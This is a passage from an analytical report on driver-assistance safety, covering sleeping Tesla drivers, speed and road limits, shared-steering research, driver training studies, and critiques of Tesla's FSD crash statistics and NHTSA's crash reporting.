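In September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. NBC News had collected the videos, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Sleep should be the easiest case for a camera to detect, since closed eyes are much more obvious than a wandering mind. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards perform when the camera can't see the driver properly. Tesla did not immediately comment. It has said that both Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's answer about texting.

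Videos like these can't show how common the problem is. Bystanders film what looks alarming, some clips may be staged, and a few seconds of footage don't show whether the car woke the driver soon afterward. Tesla owners have driven billions of miles with FSD, so 43 cases could represent a tiny fraction of trips, but most people who doze off at the wheel are never filmed. People also fall asleep in cars they steer themselves, which then drift off the road, so a sleeping driver may well be safer in a car that steers. That comparison helps Tesla only if its cars don't make people more likely to fall asleep.

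Some drivers also deliberately defeat the monitoring, and no alert schedule works on a driver whom the sensors can't observe.

In July 2026, someone filmed a driver who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h (62 mph) on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia, with two children in the car. Just before midnight on October 13, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where officers were dealing with an earlier fatal crash behind cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The Tesla's 22-year-old driver told investigators that they had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends.

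Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, and the California Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version. The driver's account is the main evidence, and a driver in that position has a motive to blame the car. If the account is true, the car failed to respond to a closed road, and the monitor failed to wake the driver or stop the car in time.

How badly the monitor failed would depend on how long the driver had been asleep. Any system that waits several seconds and then escalates its warnings in stages leaves the road unwatched in the meantime. In the 2020 Model 3, the silent stage alone, a flashing light that a sleeping driver can't see, could last 15 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph covers more than 1,500 feet. Tesla's newer monitor works differently, but the timing still matters. If the driver nodded off a few seconds before the cones, even a strict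 monitor might have been too late. If the driver had been asleep for minutes, the warnings should have escalated until the car stopped, well before it reached the cones. The vehicle's data logs could show which happened.

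## Limits on use and designs that keep the driver involved

A driver monitor can act only after its sensors detect a problem with the driver. Other safeguards don't depend on detecting one. A carmaker can restrict where and how fast a supervised feature runs, design the steering so that the driver keeps taking part, or have the person drive while the software monitors. It can also influence what buyers expect of the car through its name, advertising and instructions.

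### Limits that the car enforces

At Level 2, the driver usually has to judge whether a feature suits the road. Koopman argues that the car should do this instead, by refusing to engage the feature outside its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for) and disengaging it gracefully when the car leaves that domain. Drivers may not understand these limits, or may have exceeded them so often without trouble that the limits seem overcautious. Enforcement prevents use outside the limits whether the driver is reckless or mistaken.

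The simplest limit restricts a feature to mapped roads. After the 2016 Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to build in such safeguards. Ford, which did not sell Level 2 cars at the time, later restricted hands-free BlueCruise to its Blue Zones. The NTSB calls this beneficial because it doesn't rely on drivers to follow a rule, but the agency gives no crash rates with and without the restriction. The restriction also can't prevent failures on approved roads, and both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened where Ford allowed hands-free driving.

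Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-required mode that works at up to 113 mph, a maximum the NTSB calls "clearly excessive". At that speed, a driver who responded normally and braked hard would need about 860 feet to stop. The system first alerts a driver after they have looked away for 5 seconds, during which the car would travel about 830 feet.

BlueCruise can also work with a function that reads speed limit signs, checks them against a map and adjusts the cruising speed. But BlueCruise also runs without this function, and drivers can set the function to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so the NTSB inferred that the function was off. Even if it had been on, it could have allowed 65 mph.

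The table shows what would have happened at each speed with an attentive driver, assuming that the stopped car came into view 530 feet ahead, the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond, and the driver's car braked at 0.7 *g*.

| Speed | Stopped car in view | Distance needed to stop | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph, the posted limit | 8.0 seconds | 195 feet | 5.1 seconds |
| 65 mph, the most the speed function allows there | 5.6 seconds | 345 feet | 1.9 seconds |
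| 72 mph, the actual speed | 5.0 seconds | 410 feet | 1.1 seconds |

The 20 mph tolerance removes most of the benefit of enforcing the limit. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and probably looking at a phone, so extra time might not have helped. But the NTSB also concluded that at 45 mph the car's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

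The work zone did not restrict BlueCruise. Lane closures or narrowed lanes usually end hands-free driving, but these lanes were still wide enough. The NTSB lists allowing hands-free use in work zones with reduced speed limits among the design's deficiencies, and suggests that the car could reduce its speed tolerance there.

None of these measures would have changed much in San Antonio, where the car was on a mapped highway and only 5 mph over the limit. A more relevant limit would match the speed to what the car can do. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not respond to vehicles it has never detected moving, so Ford could cap BlueCruise at 65 mph. The NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that base maximum speeds on a system's overall capabilities, though it did not ask for a 65 mph cap. Even below 65 mph, the car slows only if its sensors identify the obstacle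 as a hazard.

A car can check its speed or its position on a map much more reliably than it can check visibility. Refusing to run in glare, fog or dust would address the crashes in which Teslas on FSD kept driving with impaired cameras, but the car would first have to detect the impairment, which FSD often failed to do. A sudden refusal is also dangerous, because it returns the steering to a possibly inattentive driver just when the road is hardest to see. Koopman recommends an alert followed by an orderly disengagement.

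Emergency braking is a backup in case both the automation and the driver miss a hazard. Drivers of the 2022 Mach-E can switch it off and still use BlueCruise, but it turns back on the next time the car starts. Neither driver in the two crashes had switched it off, so keeping it permanently on would not have prevented either crash. The NTSB still recommended that Ford require it in new vehicles whenever BlueCruise is on, because the driver may be paying less attention then. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), the protocol for its ratings, also says that a feature should not work when emergency braking or lane departure prevention is off or the driver's seat belt is unfastened.

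A 65 mph cap would add 12 minutes to a 100-mile trip for someone who would otherwise cruise at 75 mph, and many drivers would probably rather turn the feature off and steer by hand. This is the usual objection to enforced limits, but it matters for safety only if supervised driving is safer than driving by hand. If the feature's crash rate, *f* × *m* + *d* in the earlier formula, is above the human rate *h*, a driver who switches it off makes the road safer. If the rate is below *h*, an irritating limit could lead to more deaths. A carmaker that believes its feature is safer than a person therefore has a good reason to keep its limits tolerable, but it needs crash data to make that argument.

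Owners may accept limits more readily than carmakers fear. IIHS surveyed around 600 regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. They broadly accepted lockouts, and most of those who had received attention reminders found them helpful, according to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022). These answers concern alerts and lockouts, not speed caps, and come from people who had kept using their systems.

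### Steering that the driver can share

Limits on use restrict when a feature can run, but the driver still has little to do while it is running. Shared steering is meant to prevent the loss of awareness that comes from passive watching. It lets the driver move the car within its lane while lane centering stays on, and feel through the wheel which way the system is steering.

Modern cars have an electric motor that helps turn the steering. When a person steers, the motor amplifies their effort. When the automation steers, the motor turns the wheels to the angle the software has chosen. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS* (2023), explain that almost all steering systems combine these two functions by adding their torques and giving the automation an adjustable weight. In simplified form:

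motor torque = help for the driver + *K* × lane-centering torque

Raising *K* keeps the car closer to the center of the lane but makes it harder for the driver to steer away from the center. Suppose the lane-centering torque, before it is multiplied by *K*, increases by *k* for each meter the car is off center. A driver who wants to stay *x* meters off center then has to push against a torque of *Kkx*, and a steady crosswind that produces a torque *T* pushes the car *T*/(*Kk*) meters off center. Halving *K* therefore halves the driver's effort and doubles the distance the wind moves the car.

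Most carmakers avoid this compromise with an override that reduces the automation's influence on steering when the driver steers hard enough. The car tracks its lane accurately until the driver steers, and then lane centering switches off or pauses. Fuchs and colleagues attribute some misuse to this design because it gives the impression that either the car or the person drives and that the car can replace the person.

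According to the NTSB, a 2024 paper by the same team found that shared steering makes lane centering less precise but keeps drivers more engaged. Drivers can feel the car's imperfect tracking, which discourages them from relying on it too much. This feedback only works if their hands are on the wheel. Ford's steering tolerates small adjustments by the driver, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting both forearms on it.

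Fuchs and colleagues also describe a design that keeps the car's steering precise but still easy for the driver to change. The car converts the driver's push on the wheel into a change in its target position, rather than adding the driver's torque to its own, and then tracks the new target firmly. They consider this suitable for hands-free driving but not for ordinary partial automation, because such accurate steering would encourage unjustified trust.

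### Evidence on shared steering

The largest study, *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation in a Ford, Nissan or Infiniti, Tesla, or General Motors car. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, and the Tesla and GM systems did not. The owners watched videos of a car like their own driving on a clear road, passing a pickup and trailer that hugged the lane line, and passing one that had just been weaving. They then said what they would do with the system on.

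| Scenario | Would steer to one side of the lane, owners with shared steering compared with the others | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely (3% to 77%) | No clear difference |
| Pickup hugging the lane line | 26% more likely (8% to 45%) | 40% less likely (9% to 61%) |
| Pickup that had been weaving | 29% more likely (12% to 46%) | 48% less likely (22% to 67%) |

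The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The researchers adjusted the steering results for what people said they would do without the system, and the hands results for how often they usually drove hands-free.

The hands-off differences are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Faced with the weaving pickup, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of GM owners said they would keep their hands off the wheel, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. Much of the effect therefore comes from Nissan, and because each group has only two brands, it could reflect who buys a Nissan. The percentages are also stated intentions, and someone watching a video of a swerving trailer already knows that something is wrong.

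In all four groups, including those whose systems switched off, most owners thought their system stayed on when they steered. If the steering design does change behavior, it seems to do so through habit rather than knowledge. Alexandra Mueller suggested in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that drivers may be less inclined to intervene if doing so turns the system off, because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again".

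*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology on what drivers do when the automation fails. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, used a virtual-reality simulator. The car kept to 50 km/h (31 mph) on a two-lane country road and overtook slower traffic, while the participants could only steer. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied torque to the wheel continuously. In the other, the automation gave way completely when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton-meters and took over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

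At some point in every automated drive, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning. With continuous sharing, participants reacted sooner, kept a longer time to collision, and used less peak force. The study found no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation steered against each other.

Of the two safety measures, reaction time showed a much larger gap between the modes, at 1.33 standard deviations compared with 0.35 for time to collision. Part of the reaction-time gap may come from the researchers detecting the driver's response differently in each mode. With shared control they used the moment when the driver's torque began to oppose the automation's, and with alternating control they used the transfer of authority. Time to collision doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence, and the benefit there was modest.

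The experiment provides little evidence about complacency, because the participants knew the automation was unreliable and met a failure in each of eight short drives. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary and did not use state-of-the-art versions of either design. Some participants disliked parts of both designs. One felt less responsible when the shared controls seemed to force certain moves. Another felt less responsible when control alternated and there was nothing to do with the wheel.

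Holding the wheel did not prevent crashes on Volvo's test track, where drivers were slow to act because they expected the car to avoid the object. Shared steering has to change that expectation as well as keep the driver's hands on the wheel. No experiment described here has tested whether it changes what drivers expect after months of use.

With shared steering, a driver who moves over for a truck doesn't have to restart the system, but it can be inconvenient if the car wanders or the wheel seems to resist the driver. In the survey, 66% to 76% of owners in each group preferred to let the system handle things, and only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved in the steering. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, however, reports that consumers seem to prefer features that require them to stay engaged. The findings may differ because people value engagement when they think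 about safety but want to relax when they drive to work.

There is also a serious argument for precise steering. According to Mueller and colleagues, Consumer Reports and Euro NCAP hold that a reliable system intervenes appropriately more often and is easier for drivers to predict. If a less precise system makes more mistakes, it increases *f*, so the design is worthwhile only if it reduces *m* by a larger factor.

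### The driver drives and the machine watches

Fuchs and colleagues propose going further, with lane centering that stops helping when the car is well centered and the driver applies no force to the wheel. It helps again when the driver steers, much as power steering does. A driver who lets go gets no steering help until the car nears the edge of the lane, where ordinary lane keeping activates.

They tested this with six experienced drivers on a straight kilometer of road at 50 km/h, measuring the mechanical power each driver put into the wheel (torque multiplied by the wheel's turning speed). The drivers put in less power than when steering unaided but more than with conventional lane centering, and their lane-keeping accuracy also fell in between. The researchers had told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel, so the test shows that the design makes drivers do some of the steering but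 not that it keeps them attentive. All three researchers work for JTEKT, which makes steering systems.

The Toyota Research Institute has developed a system called Guardian that fully reverses the roles in supervised driving. The person drives all the time, and the software monitors the road and intervenes when it predicts a crash. This avoids the main weakness of supervised driving, which is that a person must monitor a reliable machine. Boredom does not affect the software's monitoring.

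The arithmetic also changes. If *h* is again the human crash rate, *g* the share of those crashes that the software fails to prevent, and *e* the rate of crashes that it causes by intervening wrongly, then:

crash rate = *h* × *g* + *e*

Since *g* cannot exceed 100%, the arrangement can be worse than ordinary driving only if the software causes crashes or makes drivers careless. A supervised car can be worse than ordinary driving whenever the automation alone is less safe than a person. The hypothetical middle-stage car described earlier crashed three times per million miles, compared with twice for a person. Software that prevented 40% of a human driver's crashes would cut the human rate from 2 to 1.2 per million miles, plus any crashes the software caused.

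Guardian has no published crash record, so the evidence comes from simpler technology that works on the same principle, the best example being automatic emergency braking. IIHS comparisons of police-reported crashes have found that it prevents about half of rear-end collisions. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two BlueCruise crashes, so a driver whose attention lapsed there would have had no help from them.

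The main objection to the reversed arrangement is that drivers do all the work they do now and usually notice no benefit. People also resent interventions they think are wrong. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* describes complaints to ANCAP, the safety rating program for Australia and New Zealand, that lane support takes over the steering or seems to put the occupants in danger. Drivers who feel this way may switch the system off, and because they were already driving, they lose its protection without becoming more involved.

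Carmakers can also combine the two roles, as the Mach-E did by running emergency braking behind BlueCruise. But the two systems are not independent when they share a radar and camera. In San Antonio, the car's automation, its emergency braking and its driver all failed to respond to the same Honda.

### Names, advertising and training

Some drivers misuse a feature because they overestimate what it can do. Clearer names, more careful advertising and better instruction are meant to prevent this.

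In the survey of Cadillac, Tesla and Nissan owners, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. (The NTSB gives the Super Cruise figure as 52%.) More comfortable owners also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

The names alone don't explain these differences. Super Cruise owners were the most willing to treat the car as self-driving, even though "Super Cruise" suggests an improved cruise control, while "Autopilot" and "ProPILOT" both refer to pilots. Super Cruise was the only one of the three that allowed extended hands-free driving, and its television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel and allowed the driver to adjust the steering. Automotive Fleet reports that IIHS's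 experts blamed both design and marketing. The survey can't separate the effects of design, marketing and the kind of person who buys each brand.

Advertising doesn't reliably teach owners whether their system is designed for hands-free driving either. In the later survey by Mueller and colleagues, 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought their hands-free systems were not designed for extended hands-free use, while 45% of Tesla owners thought their hands-on system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. A more accurate name could still correct some misunderstandings with little inconvenience to drivers, though the carmaker may sell fewer subscriptions.

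Training has a similar weakness, because experience tends to outweigh it. Researchers in Japan tested training in an experiment, published in 2026, with 55 people who had never used partial automation. Each heard a briefing of about five minutes, then supervised a simulated car for 15 minutes on an expressway at about 80 km/h (50 mph). One group heard only the minimum, a second heard how the system senses and controls the car, and a third heard mainly about its limits. At the end, a vehicle ahead braked hard and the car alerted the driver to take over.

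| Briefing | Drivers | Trust before (0–100) | Trust after (0–100) | Median time to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 2.7 seconds |
| How the system works | 15 | 50.7 | 64.0 | 2.1 seconds |
| The system's limits | 20 | 52.3 | 71.8 | 2.8 seconds |

Trust rose in all three groups. The briefings had no clear effect on how much it rose, how much people's minds wandered, or how systematically they scanned the road. People whose trust rose most tended to report more mind-wandering, though the correlation was weak (0.30).

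Drivers who had learned how the system works looked at its displays more and took over about 0.6 seconds sooner than those who had learned its limits. At the test speed, a car travels about 46 feet in that time. The first group's advantage over the minimum group was not statistically clear. The groups were small, and the test included only one emergency, which the car announced. Level 2 cars often give no such warning.

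DeGuzman's earlier training helped because it taught drivers to recognize specific situations where the system would fail. A general warning about fog is of little use on a clear day, and may even lead drivers to think the system is safe in good weather.

Education is meant to address unfamiliarity with the system, which the NTSB reports was not a factor in the San Antonio or Philadelphia crashes or in any of its earlier Level 2 investigations. The agency does worry about people in rental cars, who may get an unfamiliar system with no introduction. Longer training would take more of buyers' time and do little about drivers who already know the rules and have a reason to break them. Koopman describes an apparent trend of people buying highly capable Level 2 cars so they can drive home drunk, and some of them may sincerely believe that this is the safer choice.

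## Crash records of supervised features

Crash records should help show whether supervised driving is safer than driving by hand, because they reflect the driver and the machine together (*f* × *m* + *d* in the earlier formula). A fair comparison is hard to make because people choose when to switch a supervised feature on, and cars that have one tend to be newer and better equipped than cars without one.

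### Nissan and BMW

Automatic emergency braking already prevents about half of rear-end crashes, so partial automation counts as a safety feature only if it prevents some of the rest. It could do this by always keeping a safe gap, so that fewer emergencies develop. But it uses much the same sensors as emergency braking and may miss the same things.

In 2019 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS and studies insurance claims, reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. In 2021 it found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that ProPILOT Assist did not reduce them further.

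Insurance claims include many crashes on slow roads and in parking lots, where drivers rarely use these systems. In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), IIHS researcher Cicchino looked only at crashes that the systems could plausibly prevent: those on freeways and similar roads in which a car hit the one in front or drifted out of its lane. The crashes came from police reports in 17 states for 2013 to 2022 and involved 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. The manufacturers supplied data on which cars had which features, and Cicchino estimated mileage from odometer readings. Cicchino then compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the crash-avoidance features, adjusting for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

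| Cars with partial automation, compared with cars that had crash avoidance alone | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | 26% lower (0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Nissan, lane departures | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |
| BMW, lane departures | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No clear difference |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Cars with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on freeways, but the system may not explain the difference. The same cars crashed less on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and where it steers only if there is a car ahead to follow. The difference in lane departures was larger in the dark than in daylight, which suggests that some of the cars had better headlights. The people who paid extra for ProPILOT Assist may also have driven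 differently.

The slow-road check also has a weakness, because Cicchino had each car's total mileage but not its mileage by type of road. If buyers of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on freeways, that alone would have lowered their slow-road crashes per total mile, and the freeway figures would understate the system's benefit.

Cicchino left out BMW's rear-end crashes because BMW gave better emergency braking to cars with adaptive cruise control. On some models, it worked at any speed on cars with adaptive cruise control but only up to 35 mph on cars without it. An earlier HLDI study had found 25% fewer property damage claims for BMWs with adaptive cruise control, and the better emergency braking probably explains some of that reduction.

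Cicchino concluded that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS (2024), called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

The study compared cars that had the feature with cars that didn't, whether or not it was on, so it doesn't show that the systems have no effect. In one field test, Volvo drivers used theirs for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, on average. If a system is on for a share *u* of the miles and changes the crash rate by a fraction *e* while it is on, the car's overall crash rate changes by *u* × *e*. At 20% use, a system that halved the crash rate while it was on would lower the overall rate by 10%, about what Cicchino found for the BMWs. At that level of use, the confidence interval is also consistent with a system that eliminated these crashes while it was on,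 or one that raised them by 85%.

Cicchino also notes that these early designs do not represent what Nissan and BMW sell now. She summarizes a 2022 study of GM cars with and without Super Cruise, which found no meaningful difference in crash risk either but has the same problem. In GM's vehicle data, Super Cruise was never used in 28% of the cars that had it, and the drivers who did use it had it on for 40% of the miles where it was available.

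Features that work only on freeways can also prevent only a limited share of crashes. In 2021 only 6% of police-reported crashes in the US were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. FSD could in principle prevent more, because it also drives on city streets, where most crashes happen.

### Tesla's evidence for Europe

The strongest published evidence that a supervised feature reduces crashes is in a dossier Tesla prepared for European regulators. It compares Teslas with newer hardware driving on FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as emergency braking and lane departure avoidance. The data come from North American customers between January and October 2025.

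Tesla calls a collision "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. A "minor" collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 0.15 seconds without deploying one. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the feature was on at any point in the 5 seconds before it.

| Type of road | FSD miles (millions) | Major collisions with FSD | Per million miles, FSD | Per million miles, by hand | Major collisions, FSD compared with by hand | Minor collisions, FSD compared with by hand |
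|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% lower (34% to 54%) | 52% lower |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% lower (55% to 78%) | 59% lower |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% lower (41% to 57%) | 52% lower |
| Local | 82 | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% lower (21% to 55%) | 48% lower |

Arterials are main roads, and urban collectors are the busier streets within a town. All eight differences are too large to be chance. Tesla says it spent several months checking the data with RDW, including which mode each car was in and whether the vehicle's records confirmed each collision. These checks make the counts more credible, but they don't make the two groups of miles comparable.

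Tesla also compares FSD with older Teslas that have no active safety features, which raises the reduction in major collisions to between 71% and 90%. The older cars are mostly early Model S and Model X vehicles, so that reduction includes the effect of years of other improvements.

Changes in crash rates over time can help show whether drivers relax fast enough to cancel out improvements in the software. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's major collision rate fell by 40% to 43% on the three types of road other than highways, though only the drop on urban collectors is statistically clear. Rates for manually driven Teslas with active safety changed by 10% or less. FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times over the same period, so the pool of drivers probably changed too, but the drop is still hard to explain if better software brings no benefit. On highways, where complacency research would lead us to expect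 the most trouble, the rate rose from 0.10 to 0.12, a change that could easily be due to chance.

A European regulator would also want to compare FSD with European drivers, who crash less than American drivers. On highways, people driving Teslas by hand in Europe had 0.12 major collisions per million miles, the same rate as Americans using FSD. The rates were also close on local roads. FSD might do better on European roads than on American ones, but the collision data don't show by how much.

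Tesla's direct evidence from Europe is limited. Its engineers drove about 994,000 miles there on FSD without a collision that Tesla blamed on the system. Ordinary owners driving by hand in Europe have about 1.2 major or minor collisions per million miles, so they would have none over the same distance about 31% of the time. Tesla's engineering drivers also drove nearly 2 million miles by hand in Europe to collect training data and had no collisions, so they seem to be careful drivers whether or not FSD is on.

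### How easier trips lower a crash rate

Tesla calls these results "observational associations" because they don't control for traffic, weather or time of day, and says that dividing the data by road type cannot fully remove the problem.

In Tesla's own figures, FSD's major collision rate over all roads combined was 61% lower than the manual rate. Part of that difference comes from the mix of roads, because drivers did 63% of their FSD miles on highways, which have the fewest collisions per mile, compared with 46% of their manual miles. If manual drivers had driven the same mix of roads as FSD and kept their own collision rate on each type, their overall rate would have been 22% lower. FSD's rate is 49% lower than that adjusted rate.

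The same thing can happen within a single type of road. Suppose that FSD has no effect on safety at all, and that highway trips are either easy (dry, daylight, light traffic) or hard. These numbers are invented:

| | Major collisions per million miles, in either mode | Share of miles by hand | Share of FSD miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy trips | 0.1 | 60% | 90% |
| Hard trips | 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
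| Overall rate | | 0.26 | 0.14 |

In the example, FSD's overall crash rate is 46% lower than the manual rate, almost exactly the gap Tesla reports for highways, even though FSD is no safer on either kind of trip. This shows only that drivers' choices about when to use FSD could produce the result. Drivers would have to be very selective, with hard trips making up a quarter as large a share of their FSD miles as of their manual miles. Even if they never used FSD on hard trips, the gap would be 62%, less than the 69% Tesla measured on arterials.

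Selection can also bias the record against FSD. Some people may switch it on when they are tired or driving late at night, which would make it look less safe than it is. A field study of Cadillac drivers, which Cicchino cites, tried to account for this by comparing similar conditions. It found hard braking less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control alone. That suggests a real benefit, though hard braking is only a proxy for crashes.

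The comparison is also biased within a trip if the driver takes over whenever the road ahead looks difficult, because the difficult stretches then count as manual miles. Tesla also limits the FSD figures to cars with its newer hardware but describes no such limit for the manually driven cars, which may be older on average and have owners who drive differently.

Tesla's separate study of lane changes has a better control group, because the cars in both groups have the newer hardware and belong to owners who have turned on FSD in their settings. Using that control group to compare collision rates would remove some of the doubt, and Tesla already has the data to do it.

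Goodall (2024), in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, adjusted Tesla's earlier published Autopilot crash rates for the amount of freeway driving. According to Cicchino, Goodall concluded that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. The European dossier already makes this adjustment, and a large gap remains.

### What Tesla's monitoring data show about attention

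Tesla also cites driver-monitoring data to argue that FSD drivers stay attentive. Between October and December 2025, FSD made 513 million lane changes in North America. The car had warned the driver about attention in the 7 seconds before 2.5% of these lane changes, and had specifically warned the driver to look at the road before 0.6% of them.

Tesla concludes from this that drivers remain highly attentive. But a low rate of warnings can also mean that the monitor is lenient, and the San Antonio driver got no warning in the last 5 seconds. Even at face value, 2.5% is 13 million lane changes in two months, or more than 200,000 a day, that cars made shortly after the monitor flagged the driver as possibly inattentive. One exemption Tesla wanted from European rules would let the car start a maneuver in that situation.

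On highways, FSD drivers had 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles, 67% fewer than the 1.34 for people driving by hand. The driver monitoring system detects these events, and it may not work equally well in both modes. Tesla says it looks for "fatigued driving patterns" through the cabin camera. If it also relies on how the driver steers, as Ford's does, it would detect fewer tired drivers when the software is steering. The sample is also small, at about 1.6 million FSD miles, when customers drove more than a billion on highways that year. The result conflicts with the Swedish experiment, in which partial automation made drivers sleepier at night. Both could be right if steering by hand is more tiring on most trips and supervising is duller on dark, empty roads.

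Tesla's most direct evidence against complacency is a study of where drivers looked in the 5 seconds before 28,307 lane changes. With FSD on, about 92% of drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the car's screen before crossing the line. When driving by hand, 91% did so before moving left and 81% before moving right. Tesla calls this "strong evidence against overreliance or complacency".

The drivers were Tesla's own engineering staff in Europe, whose job is to test the system. Tesla says it gave regulators a further comparison with ride-along drives by people who are not trained safety drivers, and that the results were consistent, but a demonstration drive is also a poor test of what an owner does after a year. Counting a look at the screen as a safety check is generous. Drivers can also see a lane change coming, whereas complacency matters most when nothing seems to be happening.

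Tesla also reports that emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often per mile with FSD on in North America. It treats each activation as a near miss. This is reasonable for hazards the car detects, but FSD and emergency braking may both miss a hazard, as the Ford's two systems did in San Antonio, and then no activation is counted.

### Senator Markey's objections

Tesla's public claims go well beyond the evidence in the dossier. Its finance chief reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation in a letter asking NHTSA to examine such claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

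The senators object that Tesla compared crashes of its own cars in which airbags deployed with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The towing data include many milder crashes, which makes the average American driver look worse, and federal airbag data were available. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older.

The European dossier avoids both problems by comparing Teslas with Teslas and using one definition of a collision, and its results are more modest. People driving Teslas manually with active safety features had 1.7 to 3.2 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD drivers, depending on the type of road. The ratio approaches ten only on arterials and in comparison with older Teslas that lack active safety features.

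Other objections in the letter apply to the dossier too. Tesla's 5-second cutoff is much shorter than NHTSA's 30 seconds. Tesla says 5 seconds gives a driver time to recognize a hazard and take over. But if FSD puts the car in a bad position and the driver takes over and struggles for 8 seconds before crashing, Tesla counts the crash as manual. Nobody outside the company knows how often this happens. Tesla could publish its rates with both cutoffs to show whether the choice matters.

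The senators also point out that Tesla learns of crashes through the car's data connection, which a severe crash can destroy. This probably makes Tesla's crash rates too low in both modes. The missing crashes would bias the comparison between them only if FSD crashes were more likely than others to cut the connection, for instance because the car hits things without braking.

### Why the federal crash reports cannot rank carmakers

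Before 2021, NHTSA learned of driver-assistance crashes mainly from the media, owners' complaints and companies that volunteered the information, according to its first summary of the crash data reported since then. Its Standing General Order then made reporting compulsory. Under the current rules, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a manufacturer must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds before it and someone died, someone went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Until June 2025, manufacturers also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing.

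Tesla filed 2,439 of these reports through 2025, about 85% of the total. Electrek merged NHTSA's current file with its archive, removed duplicates, and counted more Tesla reports, about 2,940 through 2025 and 3,763 by July 2026, but found the same share. Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla* gave an earlier tally of more than 2,300 for Tesla and 55 for General Motors, which ranked second.

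NHTSA does not collect the miles that each company's customers drive, so these counts don't show that Teslas crash 40 times as often as GM cars. Tesla customers have driven billions of miles with FSD and many more with Autopilot, and even Electrek, a persistent critic, believes that Tesla leads in mileage. The growth in Tesla's reports is hard to interpret for the same reason. Tesla reported 1,043 crashes in 2025 and 826 in the first half of 2026, but FSD mileage was also growing several times over.

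Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. The order requires a report only when the company has "notice" of a crash, from any source, whether or not it has verified the facts. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically. Ford's remote data don't include airbag deployment, according to the NTSB, and Ford hears of most incidents through its insurance service program. Of the 35 reports Ford filed through 2025, at least 16 originated with the driver or a representative. Ford learned of one crash from a social media search and of another because the NTSB asked about it. Only two reports list the car's remote data as the source, and in one of those the driver had also reported the crash.

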